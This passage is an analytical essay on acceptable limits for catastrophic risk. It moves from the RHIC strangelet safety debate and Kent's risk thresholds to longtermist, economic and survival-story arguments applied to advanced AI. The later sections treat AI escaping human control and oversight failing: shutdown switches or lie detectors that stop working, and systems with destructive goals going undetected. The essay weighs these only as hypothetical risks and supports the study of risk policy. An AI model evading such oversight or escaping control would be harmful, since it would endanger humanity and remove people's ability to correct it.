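Two groups of physicists looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. The laboratory's director appointed one group, which included Wilczek. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) pointed out that the Moon had survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, while the collider would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in its planned ten years.

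The argument from the Moon had a possible gap. A strangelet made there would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up, whereas the collider's beams meet head-on and might leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae in 1,000 years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half, so the chance of making a strangelet in one collision would have to be below 1 in 10^19. Multiplying that limit by the collider's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives a chance of at most 2 in 100 million over ten years.

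Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent objected that the bound didn't support this conclusion. The bound allows a risk of 2 in a billion a year, which would give a 63% chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years.

Busza and colleagues had made a similar mistake. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that two of their weaker limits from the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error", but Kent calculated that one of these limits allowed about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the collider based partly on the first version, and he did not know of Brookhaven trying to get it authorised again.

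Kent also objected to calling 2 in 100 million safe even for the planned ten years. With six billion people alive, it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. For one person the risk is trivial, about the same as an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the figure by the world's population, though HSE told its inspectors to do the same multiplication for chemical plants.

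### An upper bound and an estimate

Those 120 deaths were calculated from an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. An estimate is a best judgement of how large a risk is, while an upper bound is a figure that the risk probably doesn't exceed. The true risk can be anywhere below the bound, including zero. Someone who has crossed a bridge safely 100 times can be 95% confident that the chance of a collapse per crossing is below about 3 in 100, but 3 in 100 isn't a sensible estimate of that chance. After 1,000 safe crossings, the bound would be ten times lower even though the bridge was the same.

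Kent proposed testing whether a bound is low enough by asking whether the experiment should still go ahead if the true risk were exactly at the bound. If it shouldn't, the case for safety needs other arguments besides the bound.

In the collider's defense, Busza and colleagues also listed four conditions that a disaster would require: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last, the collider can make them, and they are negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely. Kent did not dispute this reasoning, and the limits he later proposed concern only how much reassurance the survival of the Moon and stars could provide.

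That evidence also depends on assumptions about how strangelets behave. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examined ways the bounds could fail, one of which Busza and colleagues acknowledged in their revised version. A strangelet might last just long enough to start growing in the collider but, in space, decay long before a star formed around it. The supernova record could not then be used to judge the danger. Busza and colleagues thought this very contrived, but conceded that no purely observational limit was entirely satisfactory.

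The bounds from the Moon's survival don't have high confidence either. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that they are based on an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

### Kent's three limits

Kent first argued that a risk to everyone is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one, because one certain death is not negligible and killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. With six billion people alive, the chance of catastrophe has to be well below 1 in six billion. This limit applies to the whole experiment, however many years it runs.

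A risk can be acceptable without being negligible. To judge what is acceptable, Kent suggested imagining that the experiment were certain to kill a fixed number of people. He guessed that for the collider, most people would set the acceptable number of deaths somewhere below about ten, which would make the limit up to ten times higher.

The answer depends heavily on what people get in return. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and no government bans it. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 6,700 has the same expected number of deaths. If people valued AI as much as they value roads, this method alone would permit that risk, since it counts only the deaths of people now alive.

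For his second limit, Kent took a rule from the National Radiological Protection Board, which then advised on radiation safety in Britain. Operators of nuclear waste sites had to keep looking for ways to reduce the yearly risk to the people most exposed until it fell below 1 in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed five. If society won't accept more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing five people, it should not accept more than the same expected toll from a global catastrophe:

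(1 in a million × 5) / 6 billion ≈ 1 in 10^15 a year

The Board's rule was less strict than this calculation implies. Its maximum was 1 in 100,000, and 1 in a million was the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements. Using the maximum would raise Kent's limit tenfold. Kent also gave a hazard to the whole world the same allowance as a single waste site, much as extending an F-N line allows all AI together the same expected deaths as one chemical works. Basing the limit on a waste site instead of a chemical works makes it about a thousand times stricter, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

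Kent's third limit also counts people who haven't been born. He assumed that about 10 billion people would be alive at any time, that each would live for 100 years, and that humanity could last for the billion years the Earth has left. That makes 10^17 future lives, ten million times the present population, so the limit falls from 1 in 10^15 to 1 in 10^22 a year. He left out settlement of other planets, which would have lowered the limit further.

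This limit depends heavily on the billion-year assumption. If humanity would survive other dangers for an average of only 10,000 more years, the lives lost to extinction would be about 100 times the present population rather than ten million times, and the limit would be 1 in 10^17.

Kent valued future lives as highly as present ones, and cited the Board's principle of equal protection for future people. That principle leaves out people who would never be born. Kent saw this difficulty and asked who exactly would be harmed. He suggested that anyone unsure about the third limit ask whether killing everybody would be far worse than killing almost everybody, if the planet stayed habitable. People who answer no have little reason to accept the limit.

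### Whether such limits are too strict

One objection, which Kent thought partly fair, is that he counted the collider's risks and ignored its benefits. This doesn't affect his point about 120 deaths, because he was asking whether governments would accept those deaths given the collider's benefits. But it does affect the figure of 1 in 10^15, since basic research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that chance could easily be larger than 1 in 10^15. People who argue this way have to admit, however, that they are taking a risk because they think the benefits justify it, whereas the collider's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible.

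Another objection is that nobody could follow such limits, since many ordinary activities might exceed them. Kent replied that nobody had shown this with specific examples, and that Brookhaven could almost certainly have obtained much lower bounds on the risk by doing more research before switching the collider on. He accepted that society would have to reconsider the policy if it could not be applied consistently.

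His reply is most convincing for a narrow danger such as strangelets, where physicists can study a single mechanism. It is much less convincing for a broad activity such as virus research. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a year of this research has less than a 1 in 10^15 chance of ending humanity, and few people would stop all of it for that reason.

Kent also considered the view that saving lives isn't everything, since people choose risky pleasures and may not want a society preoccupied with tiny dangers. He called this arguable, but thought any other basis for policy would need wide agreement, which he didn't see.

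### The asteroid test

Some policymakers at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and the impact might well cause human extinction. Kent therefore put the yearly extinction risk from asteroids at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Under the test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. A stricter version requires it to be very small compared with the asteroid risk. The collider's risk bound of 2 in a billion a year would narrowly fail even the lenient version, although the true risk may have been zero.

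The test could become far more permissive if it were applied to all natural causes of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the natural extinction rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, a limit more than 11,000 times the asteroid figure. An AI system allowed that much risk would kill about 92,000 people a year in expectation.

But 1 in 87,000 is an upper bound on the natural rate, and it is high because *Homo sapiens* is a young species. The same reasoning applied to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about ten times as old, gives a bound roughly ten times lower, even though the natural risk is the same. A regulator who treated 1 in 87,000 as the natural rate would be permitting more risk just because our species has a short record.

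Even knowing the natural rate precisely would not justify adding to it. An artificial risk comes on top of the natural one, so a technology with the same risk as nature doubles the total, and ten such technologies make it eleven times as high. Kent compared the argument to that of an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year and defended itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He also noted that asteroid impacts can be avoided. NASA showed this in 2022, when it changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

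The stricter version of the test is easier to defend, because a risk far below the natural rate hardly changes humanity's prospects. HSE reasoned similarly when it set 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for one person. But the stricter version would be useful only with a limit on all artificial risks combined and a reliable estimate of the natural rate to compare them with.

| Figure | Chance of catastrophe | Period | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
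|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reputed limit | 3 in a million | one test | 24,000 |
| Bound that Dar and colleagues called safe | 2 in 100 million | ten years | 160 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion | each year | 8 |
| Kent, negligible risk | 1.6 in 10^10 | whole experiment | about 1 |
| Kent, waste rule | 1 in 10^15 | each year | 0.000008 |
| Kent, with future lives | 1 in 10^22 | each year | less than a trillionth |

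### What is different about AI

If physicists understood strange matter correctly, the collider's risk was zero, as Kent said. Bethe thought the same about the risk of the atomic test igniting the atmosphere. The dispute over risk limits was about how much protection people needed in case the theory was wrong.

Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, and that some of the people warning about it worked, or had worked, at the companies building the most advanced systems. In May of that year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

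The figures people give for AI are therefore mostly estimates. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks the risk is about that large, so the forecast implies 400 million expected deaths. More data might change the estimate, but nobody can dismiss it as the product of a short record, as they could with the collider's 120 expected deaths.

The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. According to the news report in *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, Tegmark found a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The constant's name doesn't quite fit, because Compton apparently didn't calculate his own figure.

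AI also has no natural equivalent of the cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them and so gave evidence that the collider was safe. The only track record for AI comes from the systems people have already built. That record is short, and those systems are less capable than the ones that cause most concern.

Biologists in the 1970s were in a position more like ours with AI. When they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, some feared that they might create deadly new germs, and they had no theory or data to settle the question. As AI Impacts recounts, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called in 1974 for a pause in certain experiments, and other biologists observed it. A conference at Asilomar the next year let most of the work resume under strict rules but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. Berg later said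 that they had overestimated the risks but that stopping had been prudent because they lacked data. They relaxed many of the rules as they gained experience, which they could do because an accident with one experiment would probably not have killed everyone.

Kent wanted society, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on acceptable limits before any risky experiment. At Brookhaven, the director chose the reviewers only after the press had begun asking questions, and one of the reviewers had made the comment that started the alarm. In a managed regime, the decision would come up again every year, after AI companies already had products to protect and customers who relied on them.

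## The longtermist case against any constant risk

Kent reached his strictest limit by counting everyone who might live in the next billion years. Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, also count those people. But they object mainly to a risk that never falls, because even a small yearly risk eventually makes existential catastrophe almost certain if it stays constant. On this view, people might accept such a risk for a while but should never accept it permanently.

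### What Ord asks for

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and extinction would mean losing all that time. Bostrom calculated that if the planet can support a billion people throughout that time, at least 10^16 lives are at stake, over a million times the number of people now alive.

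Bostrom added that people can care about humanity's survival without counting future lives. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thought we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes science, the arts and the hope of a better society. A constant risk would leave it to chance when that project ends.

Toby Ord concludes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He calls zero risk an impossible target and instead wants people to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, so that the total over the whole future stays small. He compares that total to a budget that nobody can top up and that each generation has to share with all later ones.

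Ord calls a constant existential risk of 1% per century an excellent start, but not good enough, because humanity would last only 100 centuries on average. A 1% risk per century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, the highest risk that HSE allows for any member of the public. If the risk instead began at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

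### Adding up the yearly risks

When the hazard rate changes from year to year, the chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

where r₁ is the first year's risk, r₂ the second year's, and so on. Provided that no single year makes catastrophe certain, the result is above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and zero if they don't. When the risks are small, it is roughly e^(−total).

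Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every century. The yearly risks add up to 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third. The sum over all centuries approaches 0.2, with half of it coming from the first century, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.2), or about 82%.

If the yearly risk after t years is 1 in (1,000 + t), it also starts at 1 in 1,000, but it falls to 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 years and to 1 in 10,000 after 9,000 years. The chance of surviving t years is then 1,000/(1,000 + t), which is 50% after 1,000 years, 25% after 3,000 and 12.5% after 7,000. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, but the chance keeps falling towards zero, so a risk that falls only in proportion to 1/t still makes catastrophe certain eventually. If the risk falls in proportion to 1/t², the yearly risks add up to a finite total,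 which leaves some chance that catastrophe never happens.

| Yearly risk, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Survival over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Over 100,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | effectively zero | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t² | 61% | 40% | 37% | 37% |
| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The risk doesn't have to fall every year, because one bad year adds only its own risk to the total. But if equally bad years recur forever, the total becomes infinite, even if the years between them carry almost no risk.

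Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology grows more dangerous over time while safeguards improve. If the danger grows a little more slowly than time, t, and the safeguards cut it in proportion to 1/t², the total risk is finite. If the danger grows a little faster than t under the same safeguards, the total is infinite and humanity cannot survive for ever. The two cases could look almost the same for centuries, so nobody could tell from the record whether a managed regime was keeping the total risk finite.

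### What a lower risk is worth

It may seem to follow that reducing existential risk now is worth almost any price. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this is much less likely to be true if existential risk is high. In a 2022 version of the argument, Thorstad uses what he calls the Simple Model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r (here a risk per century). The expected value of the future is then

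v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

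f × r × (v/r) = fv

Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Removing it entirely is worth only one century, because humanity faces the same risk in the next one.

Removing a risk of fixed size, by contrast, is worth more when the other risks are low, since cutting the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this reply to Thorstad. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this was at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, removing a risk of fixed size is worth roughly ten times as much as under the Stern Review's assumption.

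Lowering the permanent rate is worth far more than lowering the risk for one century. Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. Halving the risk permanently is therefore worth v/r, which roughly doubles the expected value of the future. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the future is worth about 9.5 centuries, and a permanent halving adds about ten more, compared with half a century from halving the rate for this century alone. At 1 in a million a year, a permanent halving adds about 10,000 centuries.

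In the model, choosing between two limits for AI would be one of the most consequential decisions a government could make, provided the limits were permanent. Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could change the risk in very distant centuries. He asks whether institutions founded today will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now. Even a perfect regime that lasted only three centuries would add at most three centuries to the future, unless it also left the world safer afterwards.

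### Whether the danger could pass

The most important reply to Thorstad is that risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Those that survive become much safer. Thorstad agrees that reducing risk today could then be enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He works out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century while the danger lasts:

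| Later risk per century | Roughly per year | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1 in a million | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

After a short, dangerous transition, the yearly risk would depend on the managed regime that followed. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, getting through the transition would be worth about a hundredth as much.

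Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with a total risk of one in six. Greater political unity would also help, but a country with 5% of the world's people already has a stake in their survival, and merging it into a world government would make that stake at most twenty times larger. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by far more than a factor of twenty.

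In a summary of the paper, Thorstad limits his conclusion to arguments that don't appeal to AI. This leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Bostrom makes this argument in his essay *The Future of Humanity*, and the same reasoning leads some writers to treat AI as a one-off risk. A managed regime can't simply rely on this possibility, since people need the regime because they haven't managed to build an AI they could trust with such a role.

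Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason for the risk to fall. In the growth model they presented at the American Economic Association's 2025 meeting, technology makes the world richer and more dangerous, and a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. While people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so the planner accepts new risks. As they get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard rate rises, peaks and then falls quickly enough that its sum over all time is finite. This holds even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

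On this model, a society that stopped developing at a dangerous level would also give up its chance of reaching safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an exception for cases where each new technology is an experiment with its own risk, because stopping can then avoid the later experiments. Training a more capable AI model may be such an experiment.

The result depends heavily on an assumption about safety measures. In the model, the hazard rate would fall exponentially if consumption stayed level while technology advanced, so a society could always make itself safe by forgoing growth in consumption. Nobody knows whether that is true of AI, where safeguards that worked on one system may fail on the next. Thorstad objected to an earlier draft because it assumed that societies spend the best amount on safety, although every country would rather leave the cost to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner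 think the new model is robust to his criticism, but it still relies on a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone.

### Surviving by oversight

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the case against constant risk to AI. They identify four main ways humanity could survive for a few thousand years. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, or governments might ban AI that powerful. Powerful AI might have no goal that leads it to destroy us. Otherwise, people would have to detect and disable every system that did have such a goal, which Cappelen and colleagues call oversight. A managed regime depends on oversight if it keeps very powerful AI in use without knowing that its goals are safe.

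Longtermists argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible. A human supervisor can miss an attack, and a shutdown switch or a program meant to detect when an AI is lying can fail. Even small chances of failure add up over thousands of years, unless the failures are perfectly correlated. AI systems also keep getting more capable, so old safeguards may stop working.

They conclude that oversight would have to be nearly perfect. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 3,000 years is only 5%. A 90% chance requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 28,000. That is stricter than most limits on the risk to a single person, but looser than the 1 in 100,000 that ONR allows for a major accident at one nuclear site. The main difficulty is keeping the risk that low for 3,000 years while the technology changes.

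As AI becomes more capable, it could help improve the safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety won't always keep up with danger, because now and then a new capability will appear before anyone knows how to control it. Suppose that happened once every 20 years, with a 1% chance of destroying humanity each time. Humanity would then have only a 22% chance of surviving 3,000 years, even with no risk in between. But if each episode were 5% less dangerous than the last, the chance of surviving all future episodes would be about 82%. So the argument depends on whether people get better at handling new capabilities, and Cappelen and colleagues don't show that they won't.

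Their last point, which is harder to answer, is that developers who make powerful AI safe will go on to build something more powerful, and may give up a little control for a large gain in capability. Progress in safety would then lead to stronger AI and leave the risk unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead expect the risk to fall, because people want more safety as they get richer.

The evidence for either view is weak. Cappelen and colleagues point out that developers have kept moving on from systems with almost no chance of causing serious harm to more capable ones. But the worst outcome was mild then, and people may be more careful with a system that could kill everyone. However, Bostrom notes that even a country would get only a small part of the benefit from reducing existential risk, since most of it would go to other countries and to people not yet born. A company gets even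 less of that benefit, but keeps much of the profit from a more capable model.

A fixed legal limit could encourage the pattern that Cappelen and colleagues fear. If the law allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a company got its risk down to 1 in 100,000, the company could release more dangerous models until its risk was back at the limit. ALARP is meant to prevent this by requiring reductions below the limit, but a limit that is lowered on fixed dates would be harder to evade.

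### How much the argument rules out

A constant yearly risk makes catastrophe certain eventually, but the wait can be long. At 1 in a million a year, humanity would last a million years on average, five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed so far. If the risk instead falls as 1/t, catastrophe is still certain, but the average wait is infinite because a few extremely long futures pull up the average.

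The finite-total condition is also a poor guide for choosing between regimes. A regime with a 99% chance of destroying humanity in its first year and no risk afterwards meets the condition, since humanity has a 1% chance of surviving for ever. A constant risk of 1 in a million a year fails it, yet hardly anyone would choose the first regime over the second.

Uncertainty about the risk also affects the chance of long-term survival. Suppose experts think an AI regime is equally likely to have a constant yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. Their average estimate is about 1 in 2,000, and if that were the true rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be under 1%. But their beliefs imply a chance of about 50%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is low. So we can't assume that a forecaster's estimate of next year's risk will apply every year for thousands of years.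 *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans will survive a billion years.

The future may also be finite. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature extinction is a catastrophe. Bostrom would count extinction from such physical limits as a success, provided humanity had first achieved a good part of what it could. With a finite horizon, a constant risk fits within Ord's budget if it is extremely low. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk can be at most about 1 in 9.5 million, and for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, at most about 1 in 9.5 billion.

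Every alternative to a managed regime also carries permanent risk. Governments would have to enforce a ban on powerful AI for as long as anyone could build it, and the ban could fail in any year, so it has its own hazard rate. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the world could agree on a ban, since each developer has reasons to continue. Bostrom warns that the surveillance needed to control dangerous technology everywhere could support a repressive world government. He would also count it as an existential catastrophe if a ban stopped humanity from ever developing much further, though many people would much prefer that to extinction.

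Ord's budget covers every existential risk together. If the others totaled 1 in 1,000 a year, removing an AI risk of 1 in 100,000 would lengthen humanity's average future only from about 990 to 1,000 years. AI might also reduce the other risks. Suppose the other risks totaled 1 in 2,000 a year, and a managed regime halved them but added 1 in 10,000 of its own. The total would fall to about 1 in 2,900, so refusing the regime because of its constant risk would leave humanity in more danger. An AI company using this argument would have to show that its systems reduce the other risks.

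Finally, it may be acceptable to take a risk for a while even if it would be unacceptable to take it permanently. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. If the pilot burns just enough fuel to hover, the rocket stays up longer but still crashes when the fuel runs out. To escape Earth's gravity, it needs to burn fuel faster for a while. He concludes that people should look for a path to safety rather than a state they can sustain for some time, although he admits that nobody knows the best path.

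A managed regime could be part of such a path if its risk fell on a schedule. When the yearly risk halves at regular intervals, the total risk is twice the starting yearly risk multiplied by the number of years between halvings. A regime that started at 1 in 10,000 a year and halved its risk every century would have about a 2% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. With a halving every 500 years, the chance would be about 10%. Both figures assume that the reductions continue for ever and happen on time. Safety schedules can slip, and the Dutch are already decades late with their dikes. In the faster schedule, each century's delay in making the first cut would add another percentage point.

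## What people alive now could accept: benefits, costs and consent

Much of the longtermist case depends on people who may live thousands of years from now. Someone who counts only people alive today will judge a permanent risk very differently, because most of the danger comes after those people have died.

Consider a person with 40 years left to live, under a managed regime with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction. Extinction next year would cost this person nearly 40 years of life, and extinction in 30 years' time would cost ten. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding them up gives

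expected loss = rT²/2

where r is the yearly risk and T is the number of years left. Here the loss is 0.08 years, or about a month. A child with 70 years left would lose about three months, and an 80-year-old with eight years left about a day.

If AI led to medicines that lengthened the first person's life by more than a month, they would gain more life than they could expect to lose from the risk. The calculation is the same whether the regime lasts 40 years or for ever. Each generation could accept the risk for the same reason, but humanity would last only 10,000 years on average.

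### Trading extinction risk for growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his simple model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. People choose when to switch it off. If they survive until then, the risk ends and they keep the higher consumption for good. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

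He needs to compare years of life with consumption. A typical American value for a 40-year-old's life is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years left. That is about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. At first, 1% × 6 is 6%, which is less than 10%, so people switch the AI on. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop once it is worth ten.

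How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Jones calculates that such people would run the AI for 40 years, increasing their consumption 55-fold and accepting a total extinction risk of 33%. More cautious people, whose well-being has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed, would stop after 4.5 years with a total risk of 4%, or after 2.4 years with a total risk of 2% if they are more cautious still. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, none of these people should start.

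At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the two cautious societies would, by the same formula, switch the AI off after about 50 and 25 years. With logarithmic utility, people would run it for nearly 10,000 years. A constant risk that was worth taking at first can stop being so as people get richer, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to spend more on safety.

However, a society in a managed regime probably couldn't switch AI off and keep all its benefits. Jones's second model is closer to that situation. In that model, AI permanently raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%, but adopting it carries a one-time chance of extinction. AI may also halve the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

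The model can also give a limit for a permanent risk, because a yearly chance of extinction affects people's prospects as a higher death rate does. The yearly figures below come from applying Jones's formula and inputs to a permanent risk.

| Utility | One-time risk accepted | One-time, if AI halves the death rate | Yearly risk accepted permanently | Yearly, if AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
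| Nearly logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 1 in 140 | 1 in 80 |
| Cautious | 4.9% | 29% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 170 |
| More cautious | 1.9% | 26.5% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 190 |

Longer lives matter so much because the model limits the benefit of consumption but not the benefit of living longer. Even infinite consumption would raise the one-time risk that the cautious societies accept to only 7.1% and 2.6%. Halving the death rate lowers people's yearly risk of dying by half a percentage point, so they can accept that much more yearly extinction risk.

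At 1 in 170 a year, humanity would last 170 years on average. All these limits are looser than the 1 in 10,000 that HSE allows for any member of the public, partly because the assumption about growth is very optimistic. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 3%, without lengthening life, the limits for the two cautious societies would be about 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 7,700.

The other reason is that Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He points out that many people would reject this equivalence, and that rejecting it could lead to more conservative limits. The same assumption makes limits on individual risk unsuitable for extinction.

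Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable one-time risk in the model. With a lower discount rate and no gain in lifespan, the acceptable risk falls. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future people would benefit from longer lives too.

### What removing the risk is worth

At $10 million a life, removing a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death is worth $1,000 per person each year. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $340 billion a year, or roughly 1.2% of GDP. Under ALARP, a regulator that applied the factor of ten HSE's guidance mentions for operators near the limit could demand up to $10,000 per person a year, about 12% of GDP. The spending would have to continue for as long as the regime lasted, since this year's monitoring doesn't protect anyone next year.

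These sums assume that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also considers how much safety the money would buy. He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a roughly 0.3% risk of death. His baseline for AI is a 1% chance of extinction, faced once, at the end of a decade. He assumes safety work could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%.

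Jones ran ten million simulations with other values for the risk and for how well spending reduces it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. But in a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero.

Spending nothing is also best if the baseline risk is 0.1% over the decade, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on safety would then produce about 30 cents' worth of benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject that spending, but a regulator using HSE's factor of ten would require it, because the cost is only about three times the benefit. Neither answer is reliable yet, because nobody knows how much each dollar would reduce the risk.

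Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, because following it would mean imposing extreme costs on people today for small reductions in existential risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher spending, and that governments could add whatever their citizens would willingly pay for altruistic reasons.

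Like ALARP, this kind of analysis shows when to stop paying for more safety, not whether people should accept the remaining risk. To judge whether the regime was worth having, a government would have to compare it with having no advanced AI.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century. The paper leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work supplied much of the longtermist case.

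He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

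People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, so a delay helps only if it cuts the risk enough to offset those deaths. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, launching becomes the better choice under his formula once the risk is down to about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, that would take about nine years.

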